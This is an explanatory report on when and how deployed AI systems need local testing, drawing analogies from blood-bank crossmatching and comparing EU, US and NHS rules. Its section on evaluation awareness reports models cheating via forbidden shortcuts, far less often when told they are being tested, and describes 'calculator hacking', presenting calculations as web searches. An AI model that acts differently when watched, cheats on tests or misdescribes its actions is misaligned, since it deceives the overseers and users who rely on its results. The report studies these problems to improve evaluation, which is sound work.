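Lin and colleagues call the gap between what people measure and what they claim "construct mismatch". One of their examples comes from California, where companies that test self-driving cars have had to report disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. The company with the fewest disengagements per mile may not have the safest cars, because companies choose their own routes and vehicles, and a low figure may reflect quiet roads. The state's motor vehicle department does not present the reports as a comparison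 between companies.

The lack of a single reaction also explains why a harsher general test can find a fault that a local sample would probably miss. Suppose a model mishandles a dangerous combination of two drugs. The combination comes up so seldom that the fault appears in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary discharges. If experts write cases about such combinations, the model fails one in five:

| Test | Cases | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
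|---|---|---|
| Random local discharges | 300 | 26% |
| Cases that experts wrote to be difficult | 30 | 99.9% |

The general test is far more likely to find the fault, even with a tenth as many cases. Antibody screening has the same advantage when it uses cells with a double dose of an antigen. The local sample does better only if the fault depends on something the experts left out, such as this hospital's use of "MS".

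A failure on the harsh test, however, doesn't show that the fault will matter at this hospital, which may never prescribe those two drugs together. The hospital can check its records to see how often it has prescribed them together.

A large sample of ordinary use can also reveal kinds of fault that nobody thought to look for, if they are common enough. Calculator hacking, or presenting calculations as web searches, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search through replayed conversations would have exposed it before the release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. One fairly common behavior is weak evidence that the method would catch others, and they describe the evidence as limited.

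OpenAI treats the two kinds of test as complementary. It recommends replay for problems likely to occur in ordinary use, and deliberate attacks and difficult prompts for rare but severe ones. A laboratory has less reason to divide its testing this way, because a single crossmatch reaction can detect both common and rare antibodies.

### When a result expires

A donor's red cells keep their antigens, but a transfusion or pregnancy can change a patient's antibodies. Milkins and colleagues write that nobody can predict whether or when this will happen. If a patient has been transfused or pregnant in the past three months, ANZSBT therefore accepts their test results for only 72 hours after the blood was drawn. Other patients' results can remain valid for up to three months.

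The British three-day rule counts the time until the transfusion, so if the sample is already a day old, the patient must receive the blood within two days. Doctors can extend the limit to seven days for some people who need regular transfusions and have no antibodies, but only after assessing that person's risk.

These rules tie the time limit to events that could change the result. For an AI system, the equivalent events are changes to the model, its tools, its users or its cases:

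| Change | Example at the invented hospital | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces the model | The difficult cases and a fresh random sample |
| New tools or data | The system can now read scanned letters | Tasks that use the tool, including ones where it returns nothing |
| New users | Temporary doctors start to use the drafts | Whether these doctors notice planted errors |
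| New kinds of cases | The hospital opens a children's ward | Discharges from that ward |

Milkins and colleagues say that how much a laboratory must test after a software upgrade depends on the size of the change. The retest of an AI system can be scaled the same way. Correcting a spelling in the hospital's instructions might require only rerunning its reference records, while a new model requires repeating nearly every test.

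ANZSBT also applies the 72-hour limit when the patient's history is missing or unreliable. A hospital could apply the same reasoning to its AI provider. If the provider promises to announce every change to the model, a test result can remain valid until the next announcement. If the provider updates the model without notice, the hospital should assume the result may be out of date and rerun a small set of cases every few days. Milkins and colleagues similarly say that blood banks should have a way to find out when a manufacturer changes the raw material in a reagent, and should then recheck the test's performance.

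Results can drift even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in rates of misbehavior was larger during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI had changed its instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the drift. A hospital would face the same difficulty, since it will probably edit its own instructions many times. Such drift is a reason to retest at regular intervals as well as after known changes.

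People may also use a new model differently from the old one. OpenAI warns that old conversations may no longer be representative after a major product change, a new tool, a world event or a change of season. If doctors learn that a better model can handle complicated patients, they may start asking it for summaries they used to write themselves. The failure rate could then rise even though the new model is better on every old case.

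For Lin and colleagues, the conditions of a test are part of any claim that rests on it. "The system is safe for discharge summaries" is too broad for any test to support. The hospital could defend a statement like this one:

> In March, this version of the system, with these instructions, made no serious drug error in 299 randomly chosen adult discharges from four wards. Two pharmacists checked every draft against the full record.

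Readers can see that the claim doesn't cover children, other wards or a later version. Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators state such conditions, the outcome they count and the comparison they intend to make before they interpret data from a system's operation as evidence of how it compares with others. They call this an evaluation contract. Nobody has yet tried it as a working procedure, but it would take little effort and make it harder for a vendor to claim that one hospital's result applies to another.

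A failed result can also become outdated. The kidney blockage model's performance recovered after its team addressed the causes of its poor results in its silent trial, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks in seven months. If a hospital rejected a system last year and the provider has since replaced the model, the hospital has little reason to rely on the old result.

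### Systems that recognize a test

Red cells react in a tube regardless of why the technician put them there, but a language model may respond differently if something in its input suggests that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness."

Models are fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use when asked. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. They asked 12 models to read such records and say which kind each one was. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

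Li and colleagues regard this as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, provided it answers honestly. They did not test that assumption or measure whether a model that recognizes a test changes its behavior as a result.

Realistic cases greatly reduce the problem. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations from three sources, and they also measured how often the model's written reasoning considered how people oversee or grade it:

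| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The model classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones. Traditional tests were usually recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

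Replayed conversations may still seem unlike ordinary use to the model being tested. Li and colleagues found that models judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like ordinary use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained even after the researchers replaced up to nine of the latest messages with new ones from another model. So a developer that replays a competitor's conversations cannot assume that its model will find them as natural as the developer's own.

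The evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments in which researchers added or removed signs of awareness. One found that this changed how often a model acted covertly. Another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, and a third found effects whose size and direction varied by model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that may help explain the disagreement. In that study, a model's ability to recognize a test, its tendency to act on that recognition and its control over the response varied independently.

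*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a test environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The rate dropped to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

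If Fable 5.2 behaved like this in general, a test it recognized could understate its cheating by a factor of about five. But the experiment covered a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The experiment also measured the effect of telling the model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model suspecting one on its own.

Anthropic looks for awareness of being tested inside its models as well as in what they write. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports the company's finding that signals inside Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from automated behavior audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the figure doesn't show whether awareness made the choice better or worse, or by how much. It therefore doesn't mean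 that 43% of the results are invalid.

Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to rule out awareness of being tested. Anthropic says that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had significant awareness of tests and did not always put it into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models in its study represented tests and ordinary use differently in their internal activity. A hospital that buys access to a closed model cannot inspect that activity, so it would have to rely on the developer for this information.

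Awareness of being tested can distort a result in either direction. A model may behave better because it expects to be graded or, as Li and colleagues note, worse if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

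In a silent trial, the model receives the same live records and instructions it will receive after release, so its input contains no sign of a test. This is one of the better arguments for testing in the real setting. The model could more easily recognize the hospital's difficult cases as a test, especially if staff invented some of them. To see whether this affects its results, the hospital could run a set of real cases twice, once with a sentence that calls them a test and once without. If the number of errors differs, a good result on the invented cases deserves less trust.

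The doctors in the practice sessions know that they are being tested, and no change to the model's design can prevent that. They may read every line of a draft in a session but skim similar drafts on the ward. The hospital could compare how long they spend on each draft in the two settings. If they sign twice as fast on the ward, the share of planted errors they corrected in the sessions probably overestimates the share of errors they will catch at work.

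## Which deployments need their own test, and who should run it?

Doctors at the invented hospital spent 200 hours checking drafts for a single set of test cases. Hospitals, tax offices and schools may all start using the same general-purpose model in the same month. At 200 hours each, 10,000 deployments would take 2 million hours, or about 1,000 years of full-time work.

The developer could not do all this testing even with enough staff, because it cannot see most of the settings. A company that runs its own chatbot can study conversations from users who allow it, but it does not see whether a doctor read the chatbot's draft before signing it, or which drugs the patient then took. If the company published the model as files for anyone to download, it may not know that a particular hospital uses the model.

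### Four ways to divide the work

If every deployer ran its own test, the people with the right cases, staff and workflow would do the work, and they could also decide not to go ahead. The drawback is the cost of each problem found. Suppose that all 10,000 deployers spend 200 hours on a test that detects 80% of real problems and raises a false alarm in 5% of sound deployments:

| Deployments with a real problem | Problems found | False alarms | Hours of testing per problem found |
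|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 1,250 |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 12,500 |
| 0.2% | 16 | 499 | 125,000 |

A hospital might be willing to spend 1,250 hours to stop a system that causes bleeding, but few people would spend 125,000 hours to find one chatbot that recommends the wrong novel.

Many lawmakers therefore require tests only for high-risk uses. This focuses testing where a failure would do the most damage, but not necessarily where a local test is most likely to find something new. Any incompatible transfusion can be dangerous, yet blood banks reserve the full crossmatch for patients with known antibodies. Risk categories can also miss systems that seem only to advise, such as the one the fictional rail company uses to rank applicants.

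Developers could instead test the most common settings and publish the limits of what they tested. One such test or correction helps thousands of users. The published limits must be specific, as a BenchmarkCard is about a benchmark. For example, a children's hospital could use the statement "Tested on English notes from adult wards", but not a general warning like "may make mistakes". But a developer can publish only the limits it knows about, and the deployer still has to notice that its own setting lies outside them.

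Developers may also test too little because they bear the whole cost and receive only part of the benefit. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this problem for companies that make benchmarks. If a benchmark of quality B is worth V(B) to society and costs C to make, society does best by maximizing V(B) − C. A private producer that captures only a share α of the value maximizes αV(B) − C, so it stops investing sooner. For example, if another $100,000 of testing would save users $300,000 but bring the developer only a fifth of that, $60,000, in extra sales, the developer would not pay for it. The same reasoning probably applies to tests of common settings, although the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation also gives developers reason to test.

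Finally, monitoring after release suits mild errors that users notice at once, such as a poor book recommendation, much better than rare errors that harm someone weeks later in another town. It covers far more cases than any test beforehand and includes the real users, but it detects nothing until some people have been harmed, and many failures never come to the hospital's attention. Suppose that 1% of the hospital's 20,000 summaries a year contain a serious error, that staff eventually learn of one error in ten, and that they investigate after the third report. On average, the investigation would begin after nearly eight weeks, when 30 patients had already gone home with a seriously wrong summary.

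These approaches work best in combination, with each party doing what it can see well enough to do:

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find faults that appear in most settings | Developer | One correction reaches every user |
| Publish which versions, users, languages and tasks the tests covered | Developer | Outsiders cannot reconstruct this |
| Announce changes to the model | Developer | Deployers may not notice them |
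| List local formats, abbreviations and unusual cases | Deployer | The staff know them |
| Test the live connection and how staff use the output | Deployer | Both exist only at the site |
| Report failures | Deployer | It is closest to the people affected |
| Warn other deployers about a reported failure | Developer | It knows who its customers are |

Developers of downloadable models do not have a full list of customers, so it is hard for them to warn each one about failures. A public register of failures could partly replace direct warnings.

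### Hospitals and schools that cannot test

The main objection to local testing is that small organizations lack the staff and data for it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. About 40% of all US hospitals therefore used such models and had checked their accuracy locally.

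Hospitals with high operating margins and hospitals in larger health systems were more likely to run local evaluations, so patients at poor, independent hospitals may be the least protected. The survey is three years old and covers predictive models, whose output is usually easier to check than a language model's text.

Holmes and colleagues point out that organizations without their own evaluators must rely on ready-made tools, which rarely address the questions those organizations care about most. For example, a school might have a tool that scores a tutoring system's arithmetic when its teachers want to know whether students are learning less.

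Too little data can limit a hospital's testing more than too few staff. Suppose a small hospital discharges 1,200 patients a year, and doctors stopped and restarted a blood thinner for one in 200 of them, or six patients a year. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% in this group takes 59 cases without a failure, so the hospital would need nearly ten years of records. Twenty hospitals of this size could pool enough cases in six months.

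A regional pool would also spread the cost. If a good set of cases costs $100,000 to build and is worth $10,000 to each of 50 hospitals, no hospital would build it alone, but if all 50 shared the cost, each would pay $2,000. Esposito and Zhang recommend public or quasi-public funding for benchmarks for a similar reason. They also recommend protecting the test items, replacing them regularly and publishing the procedures, because a test loses its value once developers can train on its items. A regional pool would need the same protection, as well as rules on patients' privacy.

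Pooled cases, like a standard screening panel, leave out what is specific to one place, such as the heart ward's use of "MS". They also cannot be used to set an alarm's threshold for each hospital. A small hospital could take most of its test from the pool and add a few dozen cases of its own.

Shared testing services could supply the staff that deployers lack, as outside firms did in Singapore's pilot. A testing firm can build the test cases, run the system and calculate the error rates, but a nurse or teacher still has to explain the setting and judge some of the answers. This could cut the deployer's work from weeks to a few days.

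Even with this help, some organizations will not be able to test a system. The test is still necessary, and these organizations may also struggle to notice when the system fails. A small hospital in this position can wait until a similar hospital has tested the system and published the results, or use the system only for tasks where an error does little harm.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Cooley, these include stand-alone systems used in hiring, education and credit, and systems used as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices.

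*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, which covers risk management, requires the provider, usually the developer, to test a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into service. The provider must test against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. Testing "may include" tests in real-world conditions, but it doesn't have to.

Testing a system for its "intended purpose" partly accounts for the setting, because the definition quoted in an online edition of *Article 60* includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider that sells a system for summarizing discharges from adult wards must test it for that purpose, but need not test it at any particular hospital. If it describes the purpose more broadly, it must show that the system works across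 a broader range of uses.

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires a system's data, including its test data, to take into account the particulars of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. If a provider sells an appointment system to French clinics, for example, its data should include dates written day first. This comes closer than any other part of the AI Act to requiring a match between system and setting, but a provider can meet it with data that resembles the setting, without testing the system there.

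The European Commission's *Article 26* lists different duties for the organization that uses the system. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The article does not require the organization to test the system on local cases before release. However, a hospital counts as a provider, and takes on the provider's testing duties, if it develops its own system, or pays someone to develop it, and puts it into service under its own name.

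A provider can test a high-risk system under real conditions before release, either alone or with a future user such as a hospital. *Article 60* requires the provider to submit a plan to the national authority, which normally has 30 days to object before the plan counts as approved. The test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. An annotated copy of *Article 26* shows the same dates for the duties of organizations that use the systems.

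After those dates, a provider can generally keep selling a system without meeting the new requirements if the first unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline and the design has not changed. Some buyers in 2029 may therefore get a system that never had to pass the Act's tests.

The Omnibus also removes an obstacle to local testing. To find out whether a system works worse for one ethnic group, a hospital needs to know which patients belong to that group, and EU law restricts the use of such data. Under the new Article 4a, organizations that use AI may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. The article does not require these checks, but organizations that run them must protect the data and delete it afterward.

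### US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the Office of Management and Budget memorandum known as M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to test the "high-impact" AI systems they will use. It defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The rule would cover such a system at a veterans' hospital, which the federal government runs, but not at a private hospital.

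Before deployment, the agency must develop tests and prepare plans for reducing risk that "reflect expected real-world outcomes." This wording favors realistic cases over a general exam score, but it does not require the agency to test in the office where its staff will use the system. An agency without access to the model's code or data must test another way, such as by sending queries to the service or by giving the vendor test data and getting back the results. Sending its own queries gives the agency better evidence, because a vendor running the test could use a different version of the system or adjust the system to the test data.

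The agency must also write an impact assessment, and an employee who did not help develop the system must review it. The agency must keep monitoring the system for changes in the model, the data or the context of use. Vought's definition of a "significant modification" includes a change of context that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Moving a tested system to a very different office could therefore require a new assessment, even if the software stayed the same.

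The memorandum allows several exceptions:

- Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and the agency applies the usual practices where it can. People affected should be able to opt out when possible.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver and its justification.
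- Agencies should simplify approval for uses that are closely related in context and have similar risks.

The exception for pilots makes sense because a pilot is itself a test, although the first people in it have less protection. The advice on related uses is similar to a blood bank's records check, since a good result in one office can replace a test in a very similar one.

A system can also fall outside the rule because its output is not a "principal basis" for the decision. Having a human reviewer does not automatically exempt a system, but a veterans' hospital could argue that the doctor's judgment, not the draft, determines what a discharge summary says. That argument would be weak if doctors sign most drafts unchanged.

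Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to document that they follow these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. The requirement has remained through a change of president, and Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both M-25-21 and the Biden administration's earlier memorandum to the same decade of work by civil society, industry and academia.

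### England's paired standards

England divides responsibility for health software between manufacturers and the organizations that deploy their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to deploying organizations. A manufacturer must manage clinical risks from design to delivery, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The deploying organization must assess and manage the risks of introducing and using the product.

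According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, an adopter must think about how people will deploy and use the technology, make sure that the developer complies with DCB0129, and carry out its own clinical risk assessment. The main strength of the paired standards is that an adopter can't rely on the manufacturer's documents alone. But a risk assessment is not a test, and a hospital could list "doctor signs a wrong draft" as a hazard and plan extra training without ever measuring how often doctors do this.

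The standards' legal force is less clear than some official guidance suggests. An NHS England page for developers calls compliance "legally required," but the national review says that health organizations must "have regard to" the standards, which normally means they must take them seriously but can depart from them for a good reason. Parliament has since allowed for stricter standards, with a duty to comply that can also cover software suppliers. Future versions of the two standards are likely to use these powers.

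The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before hospitals began to use today's language models. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory and said the standards lacked rules for AI. Participants also widely supported a tiered approach, with stricter requirements for higher risks. A consultation on revising both standards closed on September 11, 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

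### Guidance for US hospitals

Professional guidance for private US hospitals addresses local testing more directly. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published it in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. CHAI (2025) calls for appropriate local validation but lets each organization interpret this flexibly. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarizes part of the advice as requesting the vendor's bias data and model cards and testing on local data.

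The hospital can leave some of this work to others. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a product and whether they can validate it locally. A hospital can also contract out the monitoring, for example to the company that supplies its medical records system. The law firm Hooper Lundy adds that buyers should ask whether the vendor will refine the product after deployment. A hospital should ask this before signing the contract, because a local test is much less useful if nobody will correct the faults it finds.

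Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is voluntary. According to 24x7, the Joint Commission has since launched a certification for responsible AI use, which is also voluntary.

The four sets of rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who tests or assesses | What they examine | Must they use the actual setting? | Status in December 2026 |
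|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider | High-risk system, against its intended purpose | No, but the data must reflect the type of setting | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| M-25-21 | Federal agency | High-impact use and its expected outcomes | Not explicitly | Deadline passed in April 2026 |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Manufacturer and deploying organization | Clinical risks of health software | The deployer must consider local use, but a risk assessment is enough | Organizations must "have regard to" them |
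| Joint Commission and CHAI | Hospital, or a vendor on its behalf | Accuracy and bias | Local data, interpreted flexibly | Voluntary |

The guidance that most directly calls for local data is the only one of the four with no legal force. None of the four clearly requires a trial with the actual staff before release, so a hospital could follow every rule that applies to it and still not know whether its doctors read the drafts.

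### Sorting four deployments

Just as blood banks sort patients into those who need a records check and those who need a full crossmatch, a deployer could sort AI systems by asking about three things:

- **Harm:** Could an error that nobody catches cause serious or lasting harm?
- **Distance:** Is this setting unlike the ones where someone has already tested the same configured system?
- **Peculiarities:** Does the site have a known feature that could turn a harmless trait of the system into a fault?

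If the setting is close to tested ones and has no known peculiarities, a record check is enough. Otherwise, the deployer runs a local test, which can be short if the possible harm is limited but should be full if it is serious. A deployer who doesn't know whether the setting differs from tested ones, has peculiarities, or could lead to serious harm should assume the answer is yes.

Here is how the rule would sort four invented deployments:

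| Deployment | Serious harm? | Far from tested settings? | Known peculiarity? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A town library's chatbot suggests novels to adults | No | No | No | Record check |
| A school in Wales uses a system to draft comments on essays, which teachers edit | No | No | Yes, some students mix Welsh and English | Short local test |
| A second hospital adopts the first hospital's discharge-summary system | Yes | No | No | Record check |
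| A rural clinic's system tells patients whether to come in today | Yes | Yes | Yes, dates are day first and many patients write in a second language | Full test |

The library's staff confirm which version they are buying, read the developer's published limits and check that other libraries have used it for the same purpose. This takes a morning. Readers will notice most bad suggestions, so monitoring is enough after that.

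The school tests 60 random essays and another 30 that mix the two languages, because the random sample might include only a few mixed essays. If the system misunderstands one mixed essay in ten, the 30 extra essays have a 96% chance of revealing the problem. At ten minutes an essay, teachers need 15 hours for the whole test.

The second hospital is the most debatable case, because a wrong drug list could kill someone. But it belongs to the same group as the first hospital and has the same kinds of wards, record software and abbreviations. Its doctors rotate between the two sites. The first hospital has published its full results, including how many planted errors its doctors corrected. Repeating the whole test at the second would probably add little.

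The second hospital must still confirm that it is getting the same system. It runs the 50 reference records through its own connection and then releases the system in stages. If the hospital also had a children's ward, that ward would need a full test, because the results from adult wards would not cover it.

A rule based only on severity would have required a full test at the second hospital that mostly repeated an earlier one, and would have let the school skip the test most likely to find a problem.

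The clinic needs the full sequence, from interviews with staff to a staged release. The developer tested the system with nurses in city hospitals, who know which symptoms to mention, but the clinic's patients will describe their own symptoms. The nearest hospital is two hours away, so wrongly telling a patient to wait could do more harm than it would in a city. With only three nurses, the clinic cannot run the test alone. A shared testing service builds the cases from the clinic's old messages and calculates the results. The nurses judge the advice, and the developer corrects the faults. The clinic then decides whether to release the system.

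The rule saves a great deal of work, but it is useful only if the three questions pick out the deployments that have problems. Suppose that 10,000 deployments include 200 with a real problem, and that the rule sorts them as follows:

| Group | Deployments | Hours each | Share of problems the test detects | Problems, if the rule sorts well | Problems, if it sorts no better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
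| Record check | 7,000 | 4 | 0% | 35 | 140 |
| Short test | 2,000 | 15 | 60% | 40 | 40 |
| Full test | 1,000 | 200 | 80% | 125 | 20 |

If the rule sorts well, the tests find 124 problems, compared with 160 if every deployment were fully tested. If it sorts no better than chance, they find only 40. The work takes 258,000 hours in both cases, about 13% of the 2 million that full testing would need.

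To learn which is closer to the truth, someone has to run full tests on a random sample of the deployments that got only a record check. If 186 audits found no real problem, that would rule out a problem rate of 2% or more in that group with 95% confidence. The audits would take about 37,000 hours. A developer or a public body could pay for them, since no single deployer has much reason to. Any problem the audits found would point to a local feature that future deployers should ask about.
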